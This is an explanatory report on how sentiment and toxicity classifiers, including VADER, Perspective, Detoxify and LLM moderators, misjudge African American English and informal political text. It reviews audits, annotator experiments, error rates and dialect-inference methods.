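# Bias against dialect and informal language in sentiment and toxicity classifiers applied to political text

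## How classifiers score political text and what counts as bias

A sentiment classifier is a program that scores text on a scale from negative to positive, and an emotion classifier scores it for a named emotion such as anger. A toxicity classifier estimates the probability that readers will see the text as rude, disrespectful or likely to make people leave a discussion. Since 2019, audits have found that these programs score harmless text as hostile more often when the writer uses African American English (AAE), another dialect, a reclaimed slur or a casual style. This matters for politics because platforms and researchers run these programs on what people write about candidates, laws and protests.

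Platforms use the scores to moderate comments. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) examines Perspective, the toxicity-scoring service that Google's unit Jigsaw has run since 2017. Some sites use it to warn commenters before they post or to sort comments for human moderators, and a site can also publish low-scoring comments without human review. Large social networks are automating more of their moderation. Meta planned during 2026 to give large language models a growing share of the reviews that people had done, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026). The company blamed errors in its systems for restrictions on the No Kings protest coalition, the campaign of Brazil's president Lula and a Florida Senate candidate, according to Wallace's *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* (2026).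 Those incidents are evidence that automated systems make mistakes on political accounts, but they are not evidence of dialect bias.

Researchers use the same kind of score to measure political talk. *Bubble reachers and uncivil discourse in polarized online public sphere* (2024), for instance, uses Perspective's toxicity score to measure incivility. The practice is common, and *Toxic Bias* (2023) counts more than 1,400 documents on Google Scholar that mention Perspective.

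### Three ways to make a score

The simplest kind of classifier is a list of words with a value for each. *VADER* (Hutto and Gilbert, 2014) is a well-known one for social media. Hutto and Gilbert collected over 9,000 words, emoticons, abbreviations and slang terms, and had ten people rate each from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive). They dropped items whose ratings averaged zero or varied widely, which left just over 7,500. "Good" has a value of 1.9, "horrible" −2.5 and "sucks" −1.5. Five rules adjust these values. Exclamation marks strengthen them, capitals do the same, modifiers strengthen them ("extremely") or weaken them ("marginally"), words after "but" count for more than words before it, and a negation shortly before a word reverses its sign.

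VADER then adds up the adjusted values to get a sum *s* and scales it to between −1 and 1. The formula, in Hutto, Klein and colleagues' *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*, is *s* / √(*s*² + 15). If "good" is the only listed word in a sentence, *s* is 1.9 and the score is about 0.44. The method's great advantage is that anyone can trace a mistake back to a word or a rule. Its weakness is that it misses anything its makers did not write down. They did enter a few slang idioms by hand as positive, including "bad ass".

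Perspective's developers instead collect comments, pay annotators to label them, and train a model to predict the labels. Rieder and Skop explain that, for the early versions, at least ten crowd workers rated each comment on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic", without seeing the surrounding conversation. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that is "likely to make someone leave a ...". This definition depends on the comment's likely effect, not on whether the writer meant harm. It also leaves open who the "someone" is, which matters a good deal when writer and annotator speak different dialects.

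Perspective's stated purpose is to help people run and read discussions. Its score can be used to give commenters feedback, speed up moderators' reviews or let readers filter what they see. Separate scores cover insults, profanity, threats and attacks on identity. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a later model that first learned general patterns from web pages and about 4.6 billion comments and messages, and then trained on 38 million labelled records. It processes text byte by byte instead of matching it against a fixed vocabulary, partly to handle misspellings and disguised words. The model can therefore process unfamiliar spellings, but whether it scores them as friendly or hostile still depends on the examples and labels in its training data. Perspective closes on 31 December 2026, but a large body of research relies on its scores.

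The company Unitary trained Detoxify, an open-source alternative, on comments that Jigsaw released for three public competitions, with labels on much the same four-point scale. On the model's page, *unbiased-toxic-roberta*, Unitary warns that a comment containing swearing, insults or profanity will probably be classified as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent, even if the author is joking or being self-deprecating.

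The newest method is to give a large language model instructions. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works at Meta. The input combines a task instruction, the policy text and the content under review. The model writes out its reasoning, then gives a label (violation or no violation), and the system extracts the probability of that label. The sample prompt also includes the account's name, biography, stated country, follower count and recent posts, which is far more context than Perspective had. This context might help a model recognise friendly talk within a group, or give it another cue to misread.

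The prompt can contain the written policy alone or add examples of posts that do and do not break it. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) describes this approach under that name. Moderators can then change the rules by editing a sentence, without retraining the model. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that this is too unstable to rely on without thorough evaluation, in part because users can manipulate the model through the text they post. A bias audit also tests the model together with a particular prompt, so its results may not hold for a different prompt. Some developers instead train a language model specifically to judge whether text is safe or harmful. These guard models, such as Meta's Llama Guard, also need testing on dialect.

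### From score to decision

A score has no effect until someone picks a threshold, at or above which a post counts as hostile or a platform hides or removes it. Liu and colleagues count a post as a violation if its probability is at least τ, a number between 0 and 1. The operator sets τ using test data, based on which kind of error is worse.

Perspective's score is a probability, as Rieder and Skop point out, though it is easily mistaken for a measure of severity. In the documentation's example, which *Bubble reachers and uncivil discourse in polarized online public sphere* repeats, a score of 0.8 for "You are an idiot" means that about eight in ten people would perceive the comment as toxic. More people would be expected to object to a comment scored 0.9 than to one scored 0.6, but the first is not necessarily nastier.

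There is no standard cut-off for toxicity. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) used 0.5 with an earlier Perspective model, *Toxic Bias* gives 0.5 to 0.7 as the usual range, and *Digital Guardians* (2025) cites a recommendation of 0.7 to 0.9 for research. A comment that scores 0.6 can therefore count as toxic in one study but not in another. VADER's cut-offs for sentiment differ even more. Hutto and Gilbert counted a text as positive above 0.05 and negative below −0.05, while the vaderSentiment documentation, *About the Scoring*, gives 0.5 and −0.5. The sentence with "good" in it, which scores 0.44, is positive by the first rule and neutral by the second.

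A lower threshold catches more hostile posts but also flags more harmless ones, and no threshold avoids this tradeoff. Conversation AI, the Jigsaw group behind Perspective, advised early users against fully automated moderation because "the models make too many errors". Liu and colleagues found that when a language model reasons before it answers, its probabilities cluster near 0 and 1, because the reasoning has usually determined the label before the model outputs it. Moving the threshold then changes little, so they had to average over several rounds of reasoning to get usable scores in between.

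### Dialect, informal register and reclaimed slurs

African American English (AAE), also called AAVE or AAL in some sources, is a variety of English used in many African American communities, with its own grammatical rules. Researchers usually compare it with Mainstream American English (MAE), the variety common in US schools and news media. Three grammatical features of AAE come up often in this research. Habitual "be" marks something that happens regularly, so "they be raising the rent" means that they regularly raise the rent, not that they are raising it now. An absent copula is a missing form of "to be", as in "she the mayor". Negative concord uses more than one negative word for a single negation, as in "they ain't passed no budget". None of these sentences is rude, and the features do not identify a writer's race. Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*,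 note that not all African Americans speak AAE and that other groups have adopted parts of it.

Informal register is casual style in any dialect, including slang, swearing, abbreviations and loose spelling. A speaker of MAE who types "this budget is a damn mess lol" is using it. A reclaimed slur is a separate case, a slur that members of the group it targets use among themselves without hostile intent. The grammar may be entirely standard, and whether the slur expresses solidarity or abuse depends on who is speaking to whom, which is often unclear from the text alone.

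Real posts mix all of these, and so do many measurements. Dorn and colleagues scored tweets for how densely they used AAE features, and their list included habitual "be" and absent copulas alongside slang, compounds with "ass" and the n-word. That mix is a reasonable description of how people write online, but if a classifier rates high-scoring tweets as angrier, we can't tell from the total alone which feature was responsible. Their analysis suggests that swearing and slurs account for much of the effect, since these features influenced the models, and annotators who did not speak AAE, more than they influenced annotators who did.

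*A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, Nery and colleagues, 2024) gives examples that help separate the causes of differences in scores. Perspective scored "I can't forget you" at 0.04 and "Cant fuhgit you" at 0.24, though only the spelling differs. On one version of Detoxify, the same change raised the score from 0.03 to 0.76. In another pair, Perspective scored a sentence about friends on a porch at 0.24 and a version with a reclaimed slur in place of "friends" and some respelled words at 0.79. The researchers chose these examples as illustrations, so they don't show how often such gaps occur, but they do show how a threshold can hide a gap. At a cut-off of 0.7, Perspective would flag neither version of the first sentence and only the second version of the porch sentence, while a researcher who averages raw scores would also pick up the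 smaller gap.

VADER also reports the negative share of a text separately, from 0 to 1, and that figure was zero for all four of those sentences. However, it misreads some AAE grammar. It gives "that law has never been good for us" an overall score of about −0.34, because its code reverses the value of "good" once for "never". The AAE counterpart, "that law ain't never been good for us", scores about +0.26, because the code reverses the value a second time for "ain't". Under Hutto and Gilbert's cut-offs, the MAE complaint counts as negative and the AAE one as positive, while the documentation's wider cut-offs make both neutral. The error involves no slur or swear word, and it makes the speaker look more content than they are.

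### Negative, opposed, uncivil and hateful

Political text also exposes how loosely people use the word "hostile". Four things need separating, and an invented sentence for each will do:

- Negative sentiment: "It was a sad night for the flood victims." The feeling is bad, but the sentence attacks nobody and takes no side.
- Opposition to a policy: "Vote no on the school bond." The position is clear and the manner perfectly polite.
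- Incivility: "The mayor is a lying clown." This is an insult to a person, and one that most democracies expect politicians to put up with.
- Hate: "Immigrants are vermin." The target is a whole group, because of who its members are.

A sentiment classifier is built to detect negative sentiment. Perspective's main score is closest to a measure of incivility, and its separate identity-attack score is closer to a measure of hate speech. None of these scores measures opposition. A researcher who reads low sentiment as disapproval of a bill, or a platform that treats incivility as hate, is misusing the score, and this would be true even if the classifier handled every dialect equally well. The categories also overlap in practice. Resende and colleagues found no clear agreement in the field on what makes a sentence toxic, and noted that many authors use the term as an umbrella for hate speech,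 abusive language and racism.

A post that says "they be lying about the budget" accuses officials of dishonesty. Whether flagging it is a false alarm depends on whether the rule forbids hate, insults or harsh criticism. Auditors have to specify that rule before counting errors, then apply it identically to both dialects.

### Error rates and the meaning of bias

Once a rule and a threshold are set, a classifier can make two kinds of error. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags as hostile. The false negative rate is the share of hostile texts that it misses. The table shows both rates for invented samples of 1,000 posts. The last two columns give alternative accounts of the same 1,000 AAE posts.

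| | MAE posts | AAE posts, if the classifier is biased | AAE posts, if the sample is more hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts | 100 | 100 | 220 |
| Harmless posts | 900 | 900 | 780 |
| Hostile posts flagged | 80 | 80 | 176 |
| Hostile posts missed | 20 | 20 | 44 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 45 | 135 | 39 |
| **All posts flagged** | **125** | **215** | **215** |
| False positive rate | 5% | 15% | 5% |
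| False negative rate | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Either classifier bias or a more hostile AAE sample could explain why the classifier flags 215 AAE posts and 125 MAE posts. If the classifier is biased, it flags harmless AAE posts at three times the rate of harmless MAE posts, and 135 of the 215 flags are mistakes. If the AAE sample is more hostile, the classifier treats the two dialects alike but flags more AAE posts because more of them are hostile. The samples could easily differ in this way for reasons unrelated to dialect, for instance if the MAE posts came from a thread about road repairs and the AAE posts from a quarrel on election night. A classifier can also miss real abuse written in a dialect, which leaves that dialect's speakers unprotected.

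A difference in average scores is also not enough to show bias. Dorn and colleagues found that an emotion classifier predicted more anger in tweets from Los Angeles neighbourhoods with a larger share of African American residents (a correlation of 0.27). This could be because the classifier misclassifies AAE, because people in those neighbourhoods had more to be angry about, or because they tweeted about different subjects. A classifier is biased if it scores texts differently when they deserve the same score, so an auditor needs independent evidence of what scores the texts deserved.

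Labels from people who know the dialect can provide such evidence, since outsiders' labels may carry the bias being tested. Dorn and colleagues had 875 tweets labelled for emotion, and for the tweets dense in AAE they counted only the labels of African American annotators who speak it. Judged against these labels, SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier, found anger in 60% of the AAE tweets that had none, compared with 25% for MAE. This is much stronger evidence than the neighbourhood correlation, but it rests on three AAE-speaking annotators and on tweets from 2010 to 2014 that the researchers did not select for political content.

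The other method is to hold meaning constant and compare scores. An auditor can write the same message in two dialects or find posts with similar content in a large collection. Resende and colleagues compared similar posts, controlling for grammar and vocabulary, and several of the tools they tested still rated the AAE posts as more toxic or more negative in sentiment. This method avoids having to label every post, but it depends on the two texts meaning the same thing, and an MAE paraphrase can lose the original's emphasis or humour.

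Developers have often tested for a narrower kind of bias. Jigsaw, as Rieder and Skop report, defines "unintended bias" as a model performing better on comments that contain some identity terms than on comments that contain others. The standard check swaps words such as "gay" or "black" into template sentences. It addresses a real fault. In Resende and colleagues' examples, Perspective scored "You're white" at 0.25 and "You're black" at 0.43. But templates in standard grammar leave out dialect features such as habitual "be" and negative concord, so a classifier can pass the test and still misread a dialect. Lees and colleagues relied on a test of identity terms when they described their model as "reasonably unbiased" across languages.

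## Experiments with the people who label training data

If annotators mistake dialect for hostility, a classifier trained on their labels will learn the mistake. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) looked for this problem in the labels of existing Twitter datasets and in the errors of classifiers trained on them. They then ran an experiment that gave annotators more information about the speaker. They did not select tweets for political content, so applying the results to political posts is an extrapolation.

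The paper opens with sentence pairs from the linguist Arthur Spears. Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%. "What's up, bro!" scored 7%, while "Wussup" followed by the n-word scored 90%. AAE speakers understand the second sentence in each pair as harmless, and "his ass" here means "him". The second sentence in each pair also contains a swearword or a slur, so the pairs are weak evidence of how Perspective handled AAE grammar.

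### Labels in two Twitter datasets

Sap and colleagues worked mainly with two datasets that are widely used in hate speech research. In the first, which Davidson and colleagues published in 2017, at least three crowd workers labelled each of 24,783 tweets as hate speech, offensive or neither. In the second, which Founta and colleagues published in 2018, five workers labelled each of 99,996 tweets as hateful, abusive, spam or none.

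Neither dataset records dialect, so the team estimated it from vocabulary, using a model that Blodgett and colleagues had trained on 60 million tweets with known locations and census data on race and ethnicity. The model gives each tweet a probability of AAE and a probability of "White-aligned" English, which is the comparison group throughout the paper. "AAE" in these results therefore means that a tweet's words resemble those the model links to African American areas. The tweet's author may not be Black, and nobody checked whether the tweet uses AAE grammar.

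Annotators were more likely to label a tweet offensive or abusive if it had a higher AAE probability. The correlation was 0.42 for "offensive" in the Davidson data and 0.36 for "abusive" in the Founta data. Correlations with the more serious labels were much weaker, at 0.14 for "hateful" in the Founta data and −0.06 for "hate speech" in the Davidson data. Annotators seem to have read AAE as rude more than as hateful.

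A single common word could produce a correlation like this, so the researchers recalculated it repeatedly, each time leaving out the tweets that contained a particular word. Almost all the correlations held, except the one for "hateful" in the Founta data, which fell to about 0.05 without the tweets containing the n-word in its "-a" spellings. Because the test removes only one word at a time, it doesn't show how much of the correlation would remain without any swearing or slurs.

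How the tweets got into the data matters too. Davidson and colleagues searched Twitter for terms from HateBase, an online list of hate speech vocabulary, and annotators went on to label 77% of the resulting tweets offensive. A search of this kind finds AAE tweets that contain a listed term and passes over the many that don't. The correlation of 0.42 describes that collection, and it would be a mistake to read it as the rate at which people take offence at AAE in general. (Sap and colleagues also examined a third dataset but put little weight on it, since a single user had written 99% of its racist tweets.)

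### How a label becomes a weight

Some simple arithmetic shows how a classifier picks up such a pattern. Take a harmless dialect word, and suppose that annotators call 30% of the tweets containing it offensive, against 10% of the tweets without it. A logistic model with this word as its only feature works in log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p* / (1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of an "offensive" label:

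log-odds = *b* + *w* × (1 if the word is present, 0 if it is absent)

Annotators labeled 10% of the tweets without the word "offensive", so *b* is ln(0.10 / 0.90), or about −2.20. They gave that label to 30% of the tweets with the word, so *b* + *w* is ln(0.30 / 0.70), or about −0.85. The weight *w* is the difference, 1.35, which means the word multiplies the odds of an "offensive" verdict by almost four. Because the model has no information about why annotators chose their labels, it would learn the same weight whether the word had insulted people or the annotators had misread it.

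With a threshold of 0.5, this word alone would not get a tweet flagged, since the estimated probability is only 30%. If the tweet contains a second word with the same weight, and the two contribute independently, the log-odds rise to about 0.50 and the probability to 62%, so the classifier flags the tweet even though neither word is rude. A tweet that makes the same point in MAE, using neither word, stays at 10%.

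Sap and colleagues trained simple models, with one weight per word and label, to see which words mattered most. In the Founta data, the words with the highest weights for "hateful" were the "-a" spellings of the n-word, which are common in AAE and often friendly. In the Davidson data, "Charlie", "bird" and "yankees" received negative weights for hate speech. HateBase lists these words because they have obscure uses as slurs, so searching for its terms brought in many tweets about birds and baseball, which annotators labelled harmless. Weights can therefore reflect how researchers collected the tweets as well as how annotators judged them.

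### Error rates of classifiers trained on the labels

The study's main classifiers were neural networks, which have no single weight per word but learn from the same labels. The researchers trained one on each dataset and held back 15% of the tweets for testing. The table's second row gives the share of tweets not labeled "offensive" (Davidson) or "abusive" (Founta) that the classifier wrongly gave that label. The third row gives the share of tweets with a label other than "none" that it wrongly labeled "none".

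| | Davidson: AAE | Davidson: White-aligned | Founta: AAE | Founta: White-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% | 81.4% | 82.7% |
| Wrongly called offensive or abusive | 46.3% | 9.0% | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Wrongly called "none" | 1.1% | 7.9% | 4.2% | 30.5% |

The second row is the study's best-known result. These errors come from classifiers that the researchers built themselves, so they aren't error rates for Perspective or any platform. The Allen School, the University of Washington's computer science school, wrongly attributed them to a tool used by Twitter when it announced the study.

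In the first row, an auditor who checked only accuracy would have concluded that the classifier favoured AAE, because on the Davidson data it was more accurate on AAE than on White-aligned English. Yet it misclassified 46.3% of the non-offensive AAE tweets, compared with only 5.7% of all AAE tweets. Non-offensive tweets therefore made up no more than about 12% of the AAE tweets (5.7 divided by 46.3). This means annotators had labelled at least 87% of the AAE test tweets offensive, and a classifier that calls nearly every AAE tweet offensive will usually match those labels.

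This also means the 46% comes from a small group of tweets in a test set of about 3,700 across all dialects. I would not expect the same rate in an ordinary Twitter feed, where far fewer tweets contain terms from a hate speech list. The gap is still almost six to one in the Founta data, which has a broader mix of tweets.

The third row shows the opposite error, missing tweets that annotators had objected to. The classifiers did this more often with White-aligned tweets, although in the Founta data this figure includes missed spam. Speakers of White-aligned English were thus more likely to have rude tweets missed, as well as less likely to have inoffensive ones flagged.

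To see whether the pattern extended beyond these datasets, Sap and colleagues ran both classifiers on two large collections without toxicity labels. One had 56 million tweets with estimated dialect. The Davidson classifier gave AAE tweets an average 38.7% probability of being offensive, against 18.5% for White-aligned tweets, and the Founta classifier gave them a 24.6% probability of being "abusive", against 11.4%. The other collection had 5.4 million tweets from survey participants who had reported their own race, including 374 African American and 3,184 White people. The gaps there were smaller, at 20.0% against 13.5% for the Davidson classifier and 10.8% against 7.4% for the Founta classifier. Many African American participants presumably tweeted in MAE much of the time, which would narrow the gap if the classifiers respond to dialect. These comparisons assume, as the researchers state,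 that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another.

In Perspective scores obtained in December 2018, the correlation between AAE probability and toxicity was 0.31 in the Davidson data and 0.45 in the Founta data, but only 0.06 in 100,000 random tweets from the collection with estimated dialect. Dialect therefore explained very little of the variation in Perspective's scores for everyday tweets. Perspective could still make serious errors on the minority of tweets that contain words like those in Spears's sentences.

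### Telling annotators about the speaker

Correlations can't show whether annotators would have labelled the tweets differently with more context, so the team tested this directly. They took 1,351 tweets from the two datasets, about 350 of them in AAE according to the Allen School, and had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk rate them. Each tweet received five ratings in each of three conditions, with different workers in each:

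- In the control condition, 110 workers saw only the tweet.
- In the dialect condition, 143 workers also saw the tweet's estimated dialect, with instructions to treat dialect as a clue to the author's race.
- In the race condition, 81 workers saw a line saying that the author was, for instance, "likely Black/African American", an estimate that also came from the dialect.

Workers answered yes, maybe or no to two questions: whether the tweet seemed offensive to them, and whether it could be offensive to anyone. For tweets in African American English (AAE), the share of "yes" answers to the broader question fell from 42.5% in the control condition to 33.1% when workers were given dialect information and 30.1% when they were given race information. On the personal question, it fell from 26.9% to 23.2% and 18.0%. The researchers tested for differences in average scores, counting "no" as 0, "maybe"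 as 0.5 and "yes" as 1. The average on the broader question fell from 0.55 to 0.44 with either kind of information, a statistically significant drop. On the personal question, the drop was significant only with race information, from 0.33 to 0.25. The Allen School's announcement mistakenly presents the averages of 0.55 and 0.44 as the shares of tweets that workers found offensive (55% and 44%).

The drop from 42.5% to 30.1% is about 0.54 on the log-odds scale, or two-fifths of the weight in the example above. A classifier trained on the new labels might therefore learn noticeably smaller weights for AAE words. Sap and colleagues did not train one, so the experiment shows an effect on labels, and any effect on a classifier is an inference.

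It is also not entirely clear why the workers' answers changed. The instructions in both conditions said that certain words, including the n-word and the suffix "-ass", are considered harmless in AAE or when Black people use them. The race condition's worked examples included a basketball tweet containing "my black ass", attributed to a Black author and marked as not toxic. Workers may have learned something about AAE, or they may have given the answer the researchers seemed to want. Sap and colleagues raise the possibility that the workers, about three-quarters of whom were White, adjusted their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

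The published results cover only the AAE tweets and don't separate abusive ones from harmless ones. If workers became more lenient towards everything in AAE, the extra information would have reduced false alarms but also led them to miss real abuse. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey of the field, adds that such prompts sometimes reinforce annotators' implicit biases. Even so, the experiment shows that changing the information and instructions changed how workers labelled the same text, which the correlations could not show.

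Vanian (2019) reports in *Google’s Hate Speech Detection A.I. Has a Racial Bias Problem* that Jigsaw's chief operating officer, Dan Keyserling, said the company was working with the researchers to improve Perspective. Keyserling did not say where Jigsaw's annotators came from or whether they would receive information about speakers.

### Annotators' race, politics and attitudes

The 2019 experiment varied what annotators knew, and a follow-up, *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), examined annotators' identities and beliefs. The researchers recruited people from across the US political spectrum and measured seven attitudes, including traditionalism, belief in a "correct" English, and racist beliefs. They measured racist beliefs with the Modern Racism Scale, which includes an item on whether discrimination is still a problem in the United States.

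"Annotators with Attitudes" (Sap et al., 2022) describes two studies, each of which covers a weakness in the other. In one, 641 people rated the same 15 posts, five in African American English (AAE), five with swearing and five with anti-Black content. Each post had only one of these features, so the AAE posts contained no swearing or slurs. In the other, 173 people rated 571 posts. Each post received six ratings, two each from White conservatives, White liberals and Black annotators. This is closer to how developers build a real dataset, but the AAE posts could also contain swearing or slurs.

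The table gives correlations from the 15-post study.

| Annotator trait | Anti-Black posts rated as racist | AAE posts rated as racist | Swearing rated as offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger racist beliefs | −0.57 | 0.09 | not significant |
| More conservative | −0.44 | 0.08 (borderline) | 0.17 |
| More traditionalist | −0.24 | not significant | 0.25 |
| Stronger belief in "correct" English | −0.17 | not significant | 0.11 |

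People with stronger racist beliefs were much less likely to see anti-Black posts as racist and very slightly more likely to see AAE posts as racist. Racist beliefs account for about a third of the variation between annotators on anti-Black posts and less than 1% on AAE posts, though accounts of this study often give the two findings equal weight. No trait predicted how offensive people found the AAE posts.

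The AAE effects were clearer in the 571-post study. Conservatives rated AAE posts as more offensive (a regression coefficient of 0.14) and more racist (0.21), and the coefficient for racism rose to 0.47 on posts containing the "-a" spelling of the n-word. The effect was weak on posts without swearing or slurs and strongest on posts with the n-word, so much of it is probably a reaction to particular words. This fits Dorn and colleagues' finding that such words influenced annotators from outside the dialect most.

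The researchers had expected White annotators to rate AAE as more toxic than Black annotators did, but found no significant difference in either study. The first study had roughly 80 Black participants and the second had 35, so they could have missed a modest difference. White and liberal annotators, though not Black or conservative ones, rated the five AAE posts as slightly more racist than the five with swearing. These results don't show that hiring fewer conservatives, or more Black annotators, would by itself correct the labels.

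In a pilot comparison from October 2021, Perspective's scores for AAE posts correlated slightly more with racism ratings by White annotators than with those by Black annotators, but the difference of 0.08 was not statistically significant. The difference in correlation was larger, at 0.14, between annotators with stronger and weaker beliefs in "correct" English.

Two reanalyses from 2026 disagree about how much an annotator's background matters. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) examined four English datasets on harmful language in general, not AAE in particular. Its statistical model gave each annotator a baseline, because some people are stricter than others, and gave each text one too. The 571-post study had allowed for annotators' baselines but not for texts'. With both included, no demographic trait had a reliable effect of its own in two of the datasets, for hate speech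 and offensiveness. The remaining effects came mostly from features of the text and from combinations of reader and text. For instance, older annotators responded more strongly to hateful words. The method is designed to shrink small effects towards zero, so it would probably discard an effect as weak as those on the 15-post study's AAE posts.

In *Are we chasing ghosts?*, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026) examined whether group membership helped explain why some texts split annotators into opposing camps. Ethnicity helped explain the split in three of their four datasets. The exception was the data from *Annotators with Attitudes*, possibly because their measure needs at least three annotators from a group on the same post, and that study planned for only two Black annotators per post. They estimate that reliable results require up to 20 annotators per text, far more than most toxicity datasets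 have.

Evidence from political text is thinner. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) gathered about 3,000 sets of labels from people who read social media posts about US elections. Annotators' use of the "hate speech" label varied with their ideology (an association of 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1), and conservatives applied it more often. The study analyzed annotators' demographics but not the posts' dialect, so it does not show whether AAE posts are labeled more harshly. Replacing people with language models may not remove the problem, since *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) found bias in the models' labels as well.

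### Real offence or missing context

A sceptic can accept these figures and still deny that the labels are wrong. Perspective's developers define toxicity by the likely effect on readers. If many readers are put off by "his ass", annotators who say so are reporting a fact, and a classifier that learns this is working as its developers intended. The experiment offers some support for this view, because workers still said that 30% of the AAE tweets could offend someone even after learning that an author was probably Black and that certain words were harmless. The similar ratings from Black and White annotators in *Annotators with Attitudes* are also consistent with it.

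The usual reply is that the offence a sentence causes depends on who says it and who hears it, so a label given without that information does not measure that offence. For example, a crowd worker who sees a joke between friends on its own is not its intended audience. In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) had 828 people rate 6,822 posts about eight social groups, with equal numbers of ratings from members of the group concerned and from outsiders. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Outsiders called posts toxic more often overall, but for posts about Asian people they more often missed harm that members saw. The posts began as machine-written statements about groups, and the study did not test the effect of dialect.

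In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked annotators from the group that a slur targets to judge 100 posts per slur. For each post, annotators said whether they would want a moderation system to report it as hate speech if its author belonged to the group, and if its author did not. For the n-word, the share who wanted a post reported differed from Perspective's identity-attack score by an average of 0.42 when they imagined a Black author and 0.14 when they imagined an outsider. In effect, Perspective scored these posts as though outsiders had written them. The two averages were almost equal for a homophobic slur (0.31 and 0.30), and the difference reversed slightly for the b-word (0.18 and 0.22).

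Only six people judged the n-word posts, and they often disagreed. On whether to report a post by a Black author, their agreement was 0.17, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Knowing the author's identity therefore doesn't produce a single correct label. Two political posts printed by Chance and colleagues also show that Perspective could be too lenient. One used the b-word in an argument about Kamala Harris and gun rights, and the other used the homophobic slur against critics of the politician Ron Paul. Perspective scored both far below the share of annotators who would have reported them.

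In political speech, I think the sceptic's argument is stronger for comments under a senator's post than for a conversation among friends about the same senator. Strangers are part of the audience for the comments, so their reactions matter much more there.

However, the sceptic's argument doesn't explain why the classifiers wrongly flag AAE tweets more often than White-aligned ones. Sap and colleagues counted these errors in 2019 against the original annotators' labels. The annotators had no information about the speaker, yet they labelled some AAE tweets as not offensive. The Davidson classifier labelled 46% of those tweets offensive, about five times the rate for White-aligned tweets that annotators had also labelled as not offensive. Even if every label accurately reported offence, the classifier would still have made these errors.

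## Comparisons of scores across large collections of posts

Biased labels matter most if they affect the scores that classifiers give to ordinary posts. To check for this, researchers sort a large collection of real posts by dialect, run a classifier on them and compare the scores. They don't need to write test sentences or pay annotators, so they can use millions of posts. But they usually have no record of which posts deserved a high score, and they have to infer the dialect from the text. Most of these collections consist of everyday chat, so applying the results to political posts is again an extrapolation.

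### Inferring dialect from text

Most of these audits rely on the dialect model that Sap and colleagues used, which Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016) describe in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*. They took tweets from 2013 with map coordinates and looked up the census block group each one came from, typically an area of 600 to 3,000 people. For each user, they averaged the percentages of non-Hispanic white, non-Hispanic Black, Hispanic and Asian residents across those areas. They call the result a "rough proxy" for the user's likely demographics. After filtering, 2.8 million users remained.

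The model has one vocabulary per group, which gives every word a probability. During training, an algorithm assigns each word of a tweet to one of the four vocabularies and revises these assignments over 300 rounds. The chance that a word goes to vocabulary *k* is proportional to the product of two numbers. One is how common the word already is in that vocabulary. The other is

(*n*ₖ + 10 × *π*ₖ) / (*n* + 10)

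*n* is the number of other words in the tweet, *n*ₖ is how many of those are currently in vocabulary *k*, and *π*ₖ is the group's share of the population where the user tweets. Suppose a user tweets from an area that is 20% Black, and six of the tweet's eight other words are in the African American vocabulary. The second number is (6 + 2) / (8 + 10), or 0.44. If none of the eight were, it would be 0.11. The neighbourhood counts for as much as ten words, which is slightly more than the average tweet contained. For new text without a location, the four groups start with equal weights, so only the words affect the result.

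The vocabularies do capture AAE. Blodgett and colleagues checked 31 spellings that linguists had linked to AAE pronunciation, such as "iont" for "I don't", and found that 30 were at least as probable in the African American vocabulary as in the others combined. Habitual "be" was about 12 times as frequent in tweets by users with strongly African American vocabulary as in tweets by their White-aligned counterparts.

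However, vocabulary also reflects age, place and topic. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) includes sample tweets from the same collection. One consists only of "Smh" ("shaking my head") and has an AAE probability of 0.90. Another is a cheer for a college football team and has a White-aligned probability of 0.975. Neither contains distinctive grammar. Blodgett and colleagues found that three AAE constructions became more frequent as a tweet's AAE probability rose, but only up to 0.7 to 0.8. Beyond that they became rarer, possibly because the tweets were shorter. Auditors often keep only tweets or users above 0.8, so their samples have strong AAE vocabulary but somewhat less AAE grammar.

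The model does worse on text unlike its training data. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, applied it to web pages and asked three AAE speakers with training in linguistics to check the results. The annotators found AAE features in 45% of texts to which the model assigned an AAE probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23% of those above 0.9. Many of the others were lists of search terms or names of artists such as Lil Wayne. These results suggest caution in running the model on news comments or campaign pages, though they aren't error rates for tweets.

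The Hispanic and Asian vocabularies are even less dependable. The "Asian" one contains words from many foreign languages, and its use correlated only weakly (0.29) with the Asian share of the population in a user's area. Most auditors therefore compare only the other two vocabularies, so their results don't cover Chicano English, for instance.

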